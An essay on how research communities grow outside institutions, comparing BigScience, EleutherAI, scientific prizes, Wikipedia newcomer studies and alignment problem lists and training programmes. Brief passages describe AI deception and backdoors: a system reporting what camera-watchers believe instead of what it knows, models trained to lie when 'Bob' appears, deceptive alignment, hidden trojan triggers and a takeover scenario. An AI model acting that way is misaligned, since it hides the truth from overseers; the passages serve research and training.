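Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) found in *BigScience* that more than 1,200 people registered for the project and 365 of them, about 30%, made traceable contributions to the released work. In the Busy Beaver Challenge, only about 5% of the people on the chat server contributed actively. The difference is probably weak evidence of which project was better at including people, because Busy Beaver's server was open to any curious visitor, while Phang and colleagues describe BigScience's chat system as invitation-only.

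It is less clear what happened to the 365. Akiki and colleagues surveyed the participants at the end and got 24 replies. Almost 70% of respondents said they would join a follow-up project, but that is about 17 people, and those who enjoyed BigScience were presumably more likely to reply. Most respondents had a background in computer science. Some who joined late found it hard to get oriented, as latecomers to Polymath had. The project led to at least 16 papers besides those on the model and its training data, and to successors such as BigCode. Ding and colleagues report that members kept collaborating, though less intensely.

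BigScience also connected people with other groups. EleutherAI met Hailey Schoelkopf through it, and she became one of the two people whose work made the Pythia models possible. Schoelkopf says she was in the right place at the right time. Someone counting each group's results separately could easily credit her to both groups or to neither.

ML Collective puts training first. Phang and colleagues describe it as more a hub where like-minded researchers find each other than a laboratory with its own projects. This format may suit beginners better than EleutherAI's server, but its effect on training is harder to measure because there is no single model or dataset with contributors to trace.

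### Do open models speed up the wrong research?

Critics of EleutherAI have objected that publishing a large model with its training code and text helps anyone who wants to build a more capable one. If they are right, a volunteer laboratory could add alignment researchers while shortening the time they have to work.

EleutherAI's main reply is in *Why Release a Large Language Model*. Some safety research, especially interpretability, requires access to a model's weights, which few people outside the large companies had at the time. GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, so it seemed wise to the group to study models of that size before anyone built dangerous ones. The post also argues that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage when it published its paper on GPT-3, because the paper showed that a simple method worked if you spent enough money on it. If volunteers with donated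 computers could copy it, any well-funded group could. But the group said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do.

The 99% figure is a guess, and EleutherAI's own history weakens the argument about easy copying. Its volunteers struggled for months with badly documented software, waited through a worldwide shortage of processors, and assembled their own training text. Anyone who later used their code and data could skip much of this work. But their lead in open models was brief. Within a year of its release, GPT-NeoX-20B had dropped to joint sixth among public models by size, and the largest was as big as GPT-3. Other groups would evidently have released large models anyway, so EleutherAI probably brought such releases forward by months at most.

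The benefit to safety research depended on what the group released. It offered partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but had received no serious requests by the time of the second retrospective. Biderman and others designed Pythia for studying how models learn, and two papers cited it within a week. A newcomer can also run the smallest Pythia models on an ordinary computer. If the purpose is to help outsiders do alignment research, a set of small, well-documented models may be more useful than the largest model volunteers can afford to train.

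The objection applies to people as well as models. The skills EleutherAI taught were useful for making AI systems more capable, and some members took them to companies for that purpose. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, including EleutherAI and BigScience. They found it striking that safety hardly came up, apart from copyright and data licensing. So an open-model project won't necessarily produce alignment researchers. EleutherAI produced some partly because several core members cared about the subject from the start. According to EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, alignment began as a single discussion channel and grew into several channels and reading groups before it became a central focus.

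### What a group needs to last

Bourbaki could stay informal for decades because universities paid its members' salaries. Universities also paid most people at the Scottish Café. Buzzard's students had a professor, a computer room and a grant from Imperial. EleutherAI's volunteers had to do their research on top of full-time jobs. They could keep this up for a year or two, and then the group had to start paying people or lose them.

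BigScience's organisers considered setting up a legal entity but decided it would take too long. Staying informal let people from companies join without asking their managers for formal approval, although some companies' legal departments made it harder for employees to join a project with no legal status. Without a legal entity, BigScience also couldn't pay contributors or cover costs such as licence fees. When a deadline approached and volunteers had other commitments, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to help. Akiki and colleagues think it "far from certain" that the project would have succeeded without those staff.

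These cases support part of the claim that research capacity can grow outside institutions. People without academic posts quickly learned to do research at EleutherAI, but they used hardware from Google and CoreWeave, and many who continued in research did so in paid jobs at companies or non-profits. This need not be a failure for a field that wants more researchers, if it has enough such jobs. Otherwise, a volunteer laboratory will mostly train people for whichever employers are hiring, and in machine learning these are often companies that want more capable models.

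Mathematics groups are cheaper to run. The Jewish People's University started with a children's chalkboard on a wobbly tripod. But it couldn't replace its organiser, Subbotovskaya, who found the teachers and the rooms, phoned the students to tell them where to go, and made sandwiches for the breaks. After her death, the remaining teachers kept the seminars going for only a few months. EleutherAI survived the loss of its founders because Biderman spent a summer rebuilding it.

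Organising doesn't have to take up an expert's research time, although it did for Tao in Polymath8. Subbotovskaya had published important papers in mathematical logic, but she taught none of the courses. Two Hugging Face employees, one full-time and one part-time, managed the BigScience programme, and Akiki and colleagues strongly recommend that future projects fund such jobs early.

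## What do experiments and matched comparisons show about prizes, open calls and welcoming newcomers?

Nobody can repeat BigScience without its paid staff to see what difference they made. Researchers have made better comparisons in related settings: scientific prizes, paid research challenges, Wikipedia and the International Mathematical Olympiad. None of the studies below directly tests a problem list or a research study group, so their value here depends partly on how similar their settings are to such lists and groups.

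### Prizes and the growth of topics

A prize is a sign to scientists that a topic matters, and so is a place on a well-known problem list. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, examined 405 prizes awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each award to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines.

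For each prizewinning topic, the researchers found five topics in the same discipline that had no prize but had been growing in the same way. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference on six measures, such as yearly papers, citations and new scientists, in any of the ten years before the prize, but they diverged afterward.

| Yearly measure, ten years after the prize | Prizewinning topics compared with matched topics |
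|---|---|
| Papers | 40% more |
| Citations | 33% more |
| Scientists still publishing on the topic | 55% more |
| Scientists publishing on it for the first time | 37% more |
| Highly cited scientists from the discipline | 47% more |

The 55% difference is in the number of people, not the share who stay. A topic that attracts more people will later have more who stay, even if each person is no more likely to stay.

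The matching addresses the simplest objection, that committees reward topics that are already growing fast. It can't rule out that committee members know something the counts don't yet show, such as a new technique that experts are excited about but few have used. In that case the topic would have grown without the prize. Growth was strongest after prizes for recent work, which could mean that prizes help young topics most, or that committees are good at spotting topics that are about to grow quickly. Jin and colleagues call the relationship non-causal.

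The rule for linking prizes to topics may also exaggerate the effect. It counts a winner's total papers on a topic and requires only that some of them came before the prize. If papers published after the prize counted towards the required ten, topics that the winner kept working on would have qualified more easily.

Money seems to have mattered little. Cash prizes predicted only about 2% more growth in citations than other prizes, which fits the small part that Erdős's bounties seem to play on Bloom's site. Grants don't explain the growth either, at least in medicine. Among 2,853 topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health, funding was about the same before and after the prize.

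Even if prizes do cause topics to grow, they may do so by drawing researchers from other fields, without adding any to science as a whole. About 46% of the newcomers to prizewinning topics were publishing for the first time, and the rest had moved from other topics. Many of the first-time authors would presumably have started on another topic without the prize. This would still suit an organiser who wants one field to grow.

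### Who solves a posted problem?

InnoCentive, which started in 2001, is something like a problem list for industry. A company that has not solved a problem in its own laboratory can post it with a deadline and a cash prize, and anyone may register and try to solve it. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 of these problems from 26 companies. Up to 80,000 people had registered by then. Of these, 14,659 (18%) opened at least one full problem statement, 993 of those (7%) submitted a solution, and 59 of the 993 (6%) won. Companies counted 49 of the 166 problems (30%) as solved.

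Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed the people who had submitted solutions, and 320 gave complete answers. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their own field of expertise, from 1 (inside it) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). After adjusting for factors such as time spent, Jeppesen and Lakhani estimated that each additional point raised the odds of winning by 3.3%.

This is weak evidence that distance helps. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to twice the estimate. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams, the result was no longer statistically significant. The sample had only 39 winners, and winners were about twice as likely as other entrants to answer the survey. The average rating was 2.9, so the typical entrant was working inside their own field, though near its edge.

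Jeppesen and Lakhani also treated women as outsiders, because scientific institutions have often excluded them. They found that women who submitted solutions were more likely to win than men who did. Among all 993 entrants, 8% of the women and 6% of the men won, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The adjusted estimate is larger and statistically significant, but it depends on seven women who won and answered the survey.

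About 65% of the solvers had doctorates and another 19% had other advanced degrees, so they weren't outsiders in the sense of lacking credentials. One company couldn't work out what an unexpected finding in its research meant for toxicity. A scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography solved the problem with methods common in her field. This was fairly typical, since almost three quarters of the winners adapted an existing solution, either their own or someone else's.

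InnoCentive's problems also leave out much of what makes basic research hard. Before a problem was posted, the company seeking a solution and InnoCentive's staff wrote a two- or three-page statement of it, including the criteria for judging solutions. Solvers therefore didn't have to choose the question, separate it from the larger project or decide what would count as an answer. Winning solutions arrived after 84 days on average. Jeppesen and Lakhani consider clear criteria essential for this kind of open call, and they warn that companies may have posted only problems they thought outsiders could solve.

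A well-stated mathematical problem has some of the same advantages, so the study modestly supports the idea that a public list can reach a trained person in another field who has the right method. It provides much less evidence about whether lists create researchers. InnoCentive's solvers didn't know who else was working on a problem, and about 88% of the winners won only once. Somebody also had to evaluate roughly 1,600 submissions to find 75 winning ones, a burden similar to the one Bloom and the mathlib reviewers face.

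Larger prizes didn't bring in more solutions. People who had opened a problem were less likely to submit something if the award was high, probably because companies offered more for harder problems.

### Why newcomers left Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a good place to study retention because every edit is public and it has many newcomers. The English version's active editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007, then declined. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) examined whether the quality of newcomers had fallen or they were being received less well.

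Researchers and volunteers read the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates, and judged whether each newcomer was trying to help. The share who were held fairly steady from 2006. But between early 2006 and early 2007, the percentage of these well-meaning newcomers who had an edit from their first session reversed went from 6% to 18%, and the percentage still editing at least two months later fell from 26% to 12%.

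Halfaker and colleagues conclude that stricter quality control caused at least part of Wikipedia's decline. That is plausible, but reversed first edits can explain only a small part of the fall in retention from 26% to 12%. If everyone whose first edit was reversed had left, and everyone else had stayed at the same rate as before, retention would have dropped only to about 22%. Deleted articles and later rejections may account for more, but Halfaker and colleagues' model also shows retention falling over the years for reasons other than rejection. Each half-year's figure comes from only about 80 well-meaning newcomers. Edits were also not rejected at random, so people whose edits were reversed may have been less likely to stay anyway.

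How editors rejected the work also seems to have mattered. Some used Huggle, a program that let them reverse edits very quickly. When newcomers tried to discuss a reversal on the article's talk page, Huggle users replied 7% of the time, compared with 56% for editors who reversed edits by hand in 2010. In an experiment described in *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?*, the standard messages telling people that an editor had rejected their work worked much better when the editor gave a name and took personal responsibility for the decision.

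### Does a welcome help?

The Teahouse is a forum where experienced Wikipedia editors answer beginners' questions politely and quickly. Earlier studies had compared people who visited it with people who ignored their invitation, but the visitors were probably keener to begin with. Meta-Wiki's *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015) describes an experiment designed to avoid this problem. On 71 days between October 2014 and January 2015, researchers listed new editors who had made at least five edits within two days of registering, and randomly chose 50 a day to receive no invitation. After screening, there were 11,674 invited editors and 3,092 uninvited ones. The researchers compared these two groups in full, whether or not people went to the Teahouse.

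In the preliminary results, invited editors were over 10% more likely to edit three to four weeks later, and over 10% more likely to make five or more edits between two and six months later. Both differences were barely statistically significant, and neither would remain so after the usual correction for the six comparisons the researchers had planned. Morgan and Halfaker later reported in *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention* (2018) that invitations improved both short-term and long-term retention.

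A larger experiment on French Wikipedia found no such benefit. *Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention* (Bayer, 2021) reviews this study, in which J. Nathan Matias and colleagues sent standard welcome messages to some of 57,084 new accounts. The messages had no significant effect on whether people edited within a week or on how much time they contributed. Adding an offer of personal help made no significant difference. Matias and colleagues suggested that the Teahouse result might be a false positive caused by the multiple comparisons. They also pointed out that a Teahouse invitation differs slightly from a welcome message, so both results could be right.

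Other attempts have had mixed results:

- **A tutorial game.** In Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia*, researchers report that users loved the game but didn't edit more afterwards.
- **A page of suggested tasks.** Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage*, tested a page that offered newcomers easy, medium and hard tasks and an assigned mentor. Their experiment covered 27 Wikipedias in languages other than English. They describe the gains as modest, while Bayer (2024), in *"Newcomer Homepage" feature mostly fails to boost new editors*, describes most of the results as null.
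- **Thanks and awards.** Bayer's 2021 review mentions an experiment in which receiving thanks made new editors more likely to stay but didn't increase the time they contributed. Warncke-Wang and colleagues cite a finding that awards made contributors more productive and more likely to stay, though they don't count it among the controlled experiments.

The tutorial result suggests that feedback forms can be a misleading way to judge a reading group. Live events may have a similar weakness. Warncke-Wang and colleagues cite a study of "mapping parties", where people meet to add to OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit. The parties helped less skilled contributors at the time, but very few people kept contributing afterwards unless they were already highly experienced. Among teams that map areas for humanitarian work, those with a structure for long-term involvement kept more people.

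Editing an encyclopedia resembles the smaller jobs around research, such as correcting references on Bloom's site or fixing a definition in mathlib. In both, newcomers have to learn unwritten rules, and strangers often reject their early work. But an edit can take a minute, while a research project can take months and may produce nothing. In the Teahouse study, somebody who makes one edit after three weeks counts as retained. Staying in research usually requires an income and a supervisor or collaborators, which a friendly message can't provide. But a year of weekly meetings is a much stronger intervention than an invitation and could have a larger effect.

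A small group couldn't measure effects of the size seen on Wikipedia. If a better welcome raised retention by a tenth, from 30% to 33%, reliably detecting the difference would take about 3,800 people in each comparison group. A rise from 30% to 50% would take about 90 per group to detect.

### Olympiad students who did not become mathematicians

All these studies begin with people who have already found the topic, the website or the encyclopedia. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) looked for potential researchers who never entered research. They traced all 4,710 International Mathematical Olympiad participants whose last appearance was between 1981 and 2000. About 22% of them went on to earn a doctorate in mathematics.

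Olympiad scores predict later research fairly well. Each additional point on the 42-point scale was associated with a one percentage point increase in the share of students who earned a doctorate. So Agarwal and Gaule compared students from richer and poorer countries who had the same score and competed in the same year. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics. They also published an estimated 34% fewer mathematics papers and received an estimated 56% fewer citations. (The 34% is a difference in logarithms, which converts to about 29%.) The gaps for middle-income countries were smaller.

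Students with equal Olympiad scores may not be equally promising as researchers. Those in poorer countries might train harder because a medal can get them into a good university, or they might care less about mathematics for its own sake. But richer countries probably have better training camps, so an equal score from a poorer country could be a sign of greater ability. Agarwal and Gaule couldn't determine how much of the gap comes from weaker universities, lack of money or personal preference. They checked the jobs of the 2,272 medallists and found no sign that those from poorer countries had moved into other academic subjects or visible industry posts instead.

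About 11% of the participants came from low-income countries, so a gap of 16 points means only about 80 fewer doctorates over twenty years of competitions. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that participants overall would have published about 10% more papers if those from low- and middle-income countries had matched those from high-income ones. But both figures cover only students who reached the Olympiad. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population and sent 48% of the participants, so many more talented students elsewhere probably never got that far.

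Agarwal and Gaule suggest fellowships, recruitment by leading universities and better mathematics departments in poorer countries. They also warn that newcomers could displace others if the number of jobs stays fixed, as happened to some American mathematicians when Soviet mathematicians arrived in the 1990s. A free problem list or an online group might help a strong student who has no good department nearby, but it would do much less for one who leaves mathematics because their family needs the income.

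## Have lists of alignment problems led to research?

Alignment researchers have published lists of open problems since at least 2016, some of them for readers who had no supervisor to suggest a project. Few of these problems are stated as exactly as those on Bloom's site. Most entries describe a project to try, and someone can do it well without settling a question.

### A research agenda and a prize contest

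Six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for other machine-learning researchers. The paper illustrates five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid damage, switch off its camera so that it sees no mess, or put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying new ways to clean. The other two problems are how to supervise the robot when checking its work takes a lot of time, and how to make it behave sensibly in a building unlike the one where it trained. The paper suggests experiments for each problem but no test for when a problem is solved. A year later, researchers already employed at DeepMind turned several of the problems into simple computer games in which anyone could see whether a program had caused damage or cheated.

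In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a prize contest on one problem, eliciting latent knowledge. For example, an AI system might guard a diamond that a thief replaces with a photograph that fools the cameras. The system may have internal information that the diamond is gone. But its trainers can only reward answers that look right to them, so it may learn to report what a person watching the cameras would believe. Entrants had to propose a way to train the system to report the information it has. The organisers then looked for a situation where the method would fail, and they paid for ideas that handled the counterexamples they had already published.

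Entrants did not need a laboratory or a powerful computer. The centre received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, but nobody solved the problem. A group at EleutherAI later studied the problem by training language models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. The group found that they could usually read the right answer from the models' internal activity. There seems to be no count of how many prizewinners went on to do alignment research.

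### Nanda's list for beginners

Neel Nanda wrote the most detailed list for newcomers, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which he began posting on the forum LessWrong in December 2022. He had worked at Anthropic and now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The series opens with a guide to the basic skills and covers nine areas, from tiny language models to image models and game-playing agents. For each area, Nanda explained why it mattered, gave advice, described common mistakes, pointed to software, and listed problems. He told readers they could start research without much preparation, but that learning to do it well was hard without a mentor. He counted a failed project as a success if it taught them new skills.

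Readers had been asking for concrete problems like these. In early 2023, someone posted the question *In your preferred area of AI alignment, what is the simplest concrete unsolved problem?* on a forum, wanting problems that a neutral outsider could reliably mark as solved or unsolved. One commenter recommended Nanda's series, writing that people in alignment had thought interpretability promising for years, but an experienced researcher had only just set out specific problems with guidance for newcomers.

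Nanda gave each problem a difficulty rating and a rough guess at how long it would take. A public table with the confusingly similar title *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has 339 entries, well over the 200 in the name of the series:

| Rating | Nanda's description | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good for beginners, a few days to two weeks after learning the basics | 64 (19%) | Find out how a small model sorts a list of four numbers |
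| B | Approachable for beginners, but probably several weeks or more | About 170 (half) | Find out how a model turns a name into an email address |
| C | Harder or vaguer, perhaps a two- or three-month internship | About 90 (just over a quarter) | Find out how a model remembers phone numbers |
| D | Ambitious, with only a rough idea so far | 15 (4%) | Train a small game-playing system on noughts and crosses, then interpret it |

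Nanda thought beginners could attempt more than two thirds of the entries. Most involve small models, so someone at home could afford to run the experiments.

### How many problems have recorded work?

Jay Bailey, a reader of the series, turned it into a spreadsheet in March 2023. Bailey wrote in *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* that people could use it to find a problem that suited them, avoid repeating each other's work and look for collaborators. The spreadsheet has one column for finished work and another where people can say what they are working on.

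The best count comes from *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), a question on Manifold, where people bet play money on forecasts. The tables of problems listed finished work for 12 problems when the question opened on 20 July 2023 and for 29 by 1 January 2025. The person settling the question divided 29 by 200 and rounded down to 14%. Dividing by the 339 entries in the tables would give 9%. Forecasters had at one point expected 23%, though only eight people traded on the question.

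The pace also slowed. The first 12 problems took under seven months from the start of the series (1.8 a month), and the next 17 took over 17 months (about one a month).

In a copy of the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* from May 2025 or later, 19 of the first 98 problems have linked work. Eight of the 13 problems that Nanda rated simply A have a link (62%), compared with 11 of the other 85 (13%), though one of the eight links seems to be in the wrong row. People also preferred problems with a clear right answer. Eleven of the 33 problems about models trained on tasks like sorting or arithmetic have a link, but none of the 23 about tiny language models do.

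### Why the table gives the wrong number

The table undercounts work on the listed problems because a result appears only if someone leaves a comment on the spreadsheet and Bailey approves it. A researcher who has never seen the list won't leave one, and a beginner with a half-finished result may be too embarrassed to. One row asks how Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello, works inside. Nanda himself co-wrote a paper on this in 2023, but the row shows no finished work. He stopped recommending the list in July 2024, which gave people even less reason to keep the table up to date.

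The same table can also overstate how much research the list caused. For the problem of how models recall facts, somebody linked a 2023 paper by Mor Geva and colleagues, who had been studying the subject before Nanda wrote about it. In another entry, somebody wrote only that a paper "may tackle" the problem. People have almost certainly worked on more than 29 of the problems, but the list may have led to work on fewer than 29.

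Papers that credit the list would be better evidence, but they are hard to find. One of the clearer successes in the table is Philip Quirke's explanation of how a small model adds numbers, which takes up two rows. Quirke and Fazl Barez published it at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. So a listed problem could lead to a proper paper, although Quirke may have chosen addition for reasons other than the list.

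### The people who signed up

In 17 of the 98 rows, somebody has written that they are working on the problem or would like to. Only two of those rows list finished work that appears to be by the same person, and one other person linked some code. If these rows are typical, most people who put their names down either stopped or never reported what they did.

Several of the people in the table were students. One wanted a topic for a bachelor's thesis, another was doing a project for an online AI safety course, and a third linked a partial solution that seems to be from a final-year computing class at Yale. Five of the 17 sign-ups came after Nanda stopped recommending the list, the latest in May 2025. A problem list can therefore keep attracting beginners after experts stop recommending it.

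At least two people who signed up went on to do research in the field. Bart Bussmann signed up for a beginner problem in May 2023 and published interpretability papers with Nanda in 2024. Evan Anders, an astrophysicist, signed up in November 2023 and also published interpretability research in 2024. But Bussmann had already published in machine learning, and Anders was a trained scientist, so both may have been entering the field anyway when they found the list.

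The list's influence is also hard to separate from Nanda's own. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he has mentored about 50 people in four years, and seven of them now do important work at leading AI companies. No comparable figure exists for people who only read the list. The eleven posts in the series have a total of 29 comments on LessWrong, so readers got little help there. Nanda sent them to chat servers to find collaborators, and some took up his problems in fellowships, where they also had a mentor.

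### Ngo's list four years later

In 2022 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, published a list of 26 papers and blog posts on alignment that he thought somebody should write. Most were conceptual rather than experimental, and he described each in a sentence or two. For example, he wanted a paper on deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that its trainers won't change its goals. He suggested telling GPT-3 that it was in training and asking it to act so that its weights would change as little as possible.

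In 2026 another alignment researcher went through all 26 in a post written quickly for a writing residency. The post comments on the projects without grading them, so this grouping is approximate:

| State of the project in 2026 | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Done | 8 | A realistic scenario of an AI takeover |
| Already done before Ngo listed it | 2 | A comparison of learning by imitation with a type of learning by reward |
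| Partly done | 4 | A detailed plan for aligning AI with every method now available |
| Not done, and still open or worth a short post | 7 | A formal account of why training might favour models with large-scale goals |
| Not done, and overtaken by events | 5 | Whether models would become aware of their situation gradually or suddenly |

The share of projects finished from Ngo's list (8 of 26, or 31%) is not comparable with the lower share for Nanda's list, because the two were counted differently. Bailey's table for Nanda's list depends on reports, while the count for Ngo's list comes from one knowledgeable person recalling work that matched the descriptions. Doing the same for Nanda's list would probably find many more finished problems.

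The finished projects also don't show that Ngo's list had much effect. Researchers at Anthropic published the best-known experiments on deceptive models in 2024, and they had their own reasons for studying the subject. The AI Futures Project wrote its takeover scenario, *AI 2027*, as a forecast. Two projects have a closer link to the list. Ngo's own exercises for beginners grew into a widely used introductory course. Later in 2022, the person who wrote the retrospective published one of the critiques Ngo wanted.

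Most of the projects that needed experiments are now done, and most of the conceptual ones are still open. The retrospective suggests that the formal account of large-scale goals, which nobody has written, may be the most valuable of all, since people need it to interpret the alignment tests they now run. Researchers can run an experiment once models are good enough, but better models don't make it clear how to formulate a vague idea. It probably also matters that a one-sentence project description is very little help to someone without a mentor.

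### Newer lists and funded calls

Apollo Research, a nonprofit in London, published more than 45 interpretability project ideas in July 2024 because its team had more ideas than it could work on. It called lists like Nanda's "very useful for people breaking into the field", but his was over a year and a half old by then and no longer reflected current research. Apollo put a team member's name beside each idea and invited readers to get in touch. One idea was to take a tiny model trained on children's stories, write ordinary code for every pattern anyone could find in it, and see how close the code came to the model's performance.

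*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) was written for a different audience. It reviews the field and describes where its methods need to improve, how people might apply them, and what social and political problems they raise. Nanda and 28 other researchers, from 18 organisations in all, wrote it. Fifteen of the 29 worked at nonprofits or start-ups, nine at universities and five at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. By this rough measure, people outside universities and the large companies now help to set the field's problems as well as work on them. But the review doesn't rate problems by difficulty, and a beginner would struggle to turn most of it into a first project.

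Researchers have cited the review, for example in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), a paper about very small models. But a citation shows only that the authors knew of the review, and researchers often cite such reviews as background in an introduction.

Funders have also started to offer grants for work on listed problems. In February 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. The UK AI Security Institute followed in July with the Alignment Project, which had more than £15 million and a list of questions for researchers in fields such as mathematics and economics. These grants can pay a newcomer's salary, but applicants need a convincing proposal, so most of the money probably goes to people who can already do research.

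### A test with known answers

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, challenged people to study two small neural networks he had trained and work out the secret rules he had used to label their training data. Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that interpretability researchers had usually picked tasks they expected to be able to explain, whereas here he picked the tasks for them.

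The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two groups by their similarity to one image Casper had chosen. Very similar and very different images went into one group, and those in between went into the other. The second network sorted pairs of numbers by a much messier rule that involved squares, square roots, remainders and several arbitrary constants.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both as a team. In the first network, they found some parts that responded to Casper's image and others to its opposite. If either responded, the network put the image in the first group. To test this explanation, they swapped out internal values that shouldn't matter if it was right, and checked that the network gave the same answers.

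They didn't find the rule for the second network and argued that nobody realistically could. The network hadn't learned Casper's rule. It seemed to label each pair of numbers by its similarity to nearby pairs from training, and did almost all of this in its first step, which converts the numbers into internal values. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk", but he would have liked to know why the network made mistakes only near certain curved boundaries. He thought the result was bad news for anyone who hopes to find a neat program inside every network.

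The challenges were a good test of methods but a poor way to recruit researchers. Besides the two winners, Casper heard from several people who tried and got stuck. One person found the first rule by experimenting with the network's inputs, without using interpretability, because Casper had given too large a hint. The winners were doctoral students, Heimersheim in astronomy and Hobbhahn in machine learning, and both had already started working on alignment. Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research later that year, and Heimersheim was working there by January 2025. Casper and Nanda gave the $1,500 prize money to a charity at the winners' request, so the winners probably didn't enter for the money.

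Casper's next contest used larger image networks with hidden triggers, called trojans, that make a network misidentify a picture. Entrants had to produce images to help people recognise the triggers. With the best existing method, people picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing. The 2024 entries set a new record, but people still couldn't identify the triggers reliably.

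### Do lists steer people towards easy problems?

Casper complained more broadly about what he called "streetlight interpretability", after the old joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. He thought researchers had spent years explaining small models on convenient tasks and had produced almost no tools that engineers used. A list for beginners could make this worse by sending more people to the same tasks.

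Nanda's list is open to this objection, as he partly admitted at the start. He chose concrete problems that newcomers could most easily make progress on, and warned that many important directions were less concrete. He also marked the problems he found most exciting. But Bailey's spreadsheet has a column for difficulty and none for excitement or importance, and Bailey expected people to sort it by difficulty. The high share of A-rated problems with linked work fits the objection, although people are also more likely to finish easy problems, whatever their reason for choosing them.

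Other lists have tried to mark importance separately. LessWrong's index page *Open problems* includes *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a June 2022 list that scores each area for importance, neglect and tractability, so someone choosing a project can at least see how much importance they would give up by taking an easier one. Research on making models averse to seeking power, for example, scored three out of three for importance but two for tractability.

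Judgements about which problems are important also go out of date. When Nanda stopped recommending his list in 2024, his main example of what it lacked was sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into many parts that are easier to interpret. In March 2025 his own team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving them lower priority after disappointing results. 80,000 Hours reports that he has since changed his mind about how interpretability as a whole is likely to help. A beginner who chose the problem that looked most important in 2024 might have found it less fashionable, and perhaps less useful, a year later.

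A reader replied to Casper that small problems need few resources, are open to more people, and let a researcher study one difficulty at a time. People can try a new method on them and drop it if it fails on larger models. Casper answered that small problems and hand-picked tasks were partly why the field had achieved so little. The two were partly talking about different things, since Casper was judging the field's findings. A beginner's project can be worthwhile even if nobody else uses the result, just as students in other sciences spend years on exercises that no established researcher would publish.

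The reply holds only if people move on. By September 2025, Nanda was advising newcomers to spend no more than a month on the basics, then do practice projects of one to five days each before trying anything longer. At that pace, someone could do several A-rated problems in a few weeks. Bailey's spreadsheet has 17 sign-ups but no place to record what people did next, so it doesn't show whether they used the problems this way.

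## How many alignment researchers do camps, fellowships and courses add?

Readers of a problem list are mostly anonymous, but the organisers of a training programme know who took part, so someone can look up the participants years later. Alignment research now has programmes for most stages of a newcomer's progress, from reading groups to a year of paid research. Two of them, AI Safety Camp and MATS, have unusually good public data on what their participants did next.

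### From open courses to MATS

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs free online courses in which small groups discuss readings with a facilitator. Richard Ngo designed the original curriculum for its introductory course, AI Safety Fundamentals. cleverhack lists two BlueDot courses, one on strategy for very capable AI and one on governing it, with deadlines a week apart in November 2026. Apart Research holds weekend hackathons, where teams try to finish a small research project, and runs a fellowship for longer projects. It scheduled a hackathon on "swarm alignment" for 6–8 November. Newcomers get some feedback at these events, but no long-term research supervision.

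At AI Safety Camp, newcomers join a team under a research lead, who proposes the project. The organisers set a lower bar for research leads than MATS does for mentors, so the camp can take more people, but some leads are still learning to run a project. SPAR also matches part-time participants with supervisors online, and it listed 137 projects for spring 2026. MATS is full-time and usually in person, and each fellow has a mentor and a research manager.

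| | AI Safety Camp | SPAR | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 130 participants at the ninth camp | 137 projects in spring 2026 | 126 offers for summer 2026 |
| Share admitted | About 80% in 2018, as one alumnus recalls | About 20%, typical of part-time remote programmes | 5.7% |
| Commitment | Part-time, online | Part-time, online | 12 weeks full-time, and 6–12 months more for about 75% |
| Cost | $60,000–300,000 a year for the whole camp (proposed) | No stipends | $15,000 stipend and $24,000 of computing per fellow, plus housing and staff |
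| Mentoring | A research lead for each team | A supervisor for each project | About 100 mentors for 120 fellows |

MATS's computing budget for the winter 2027 programme is twice what it offered the summer before. MATS has also started a residency for people with their own research agendas, which pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and takes up to 30 people annually. Some company programmes are even harder to enter, such as the Anthropic Fellows Program, for which cleverhack cites an acceptance rate of about 1.6%.

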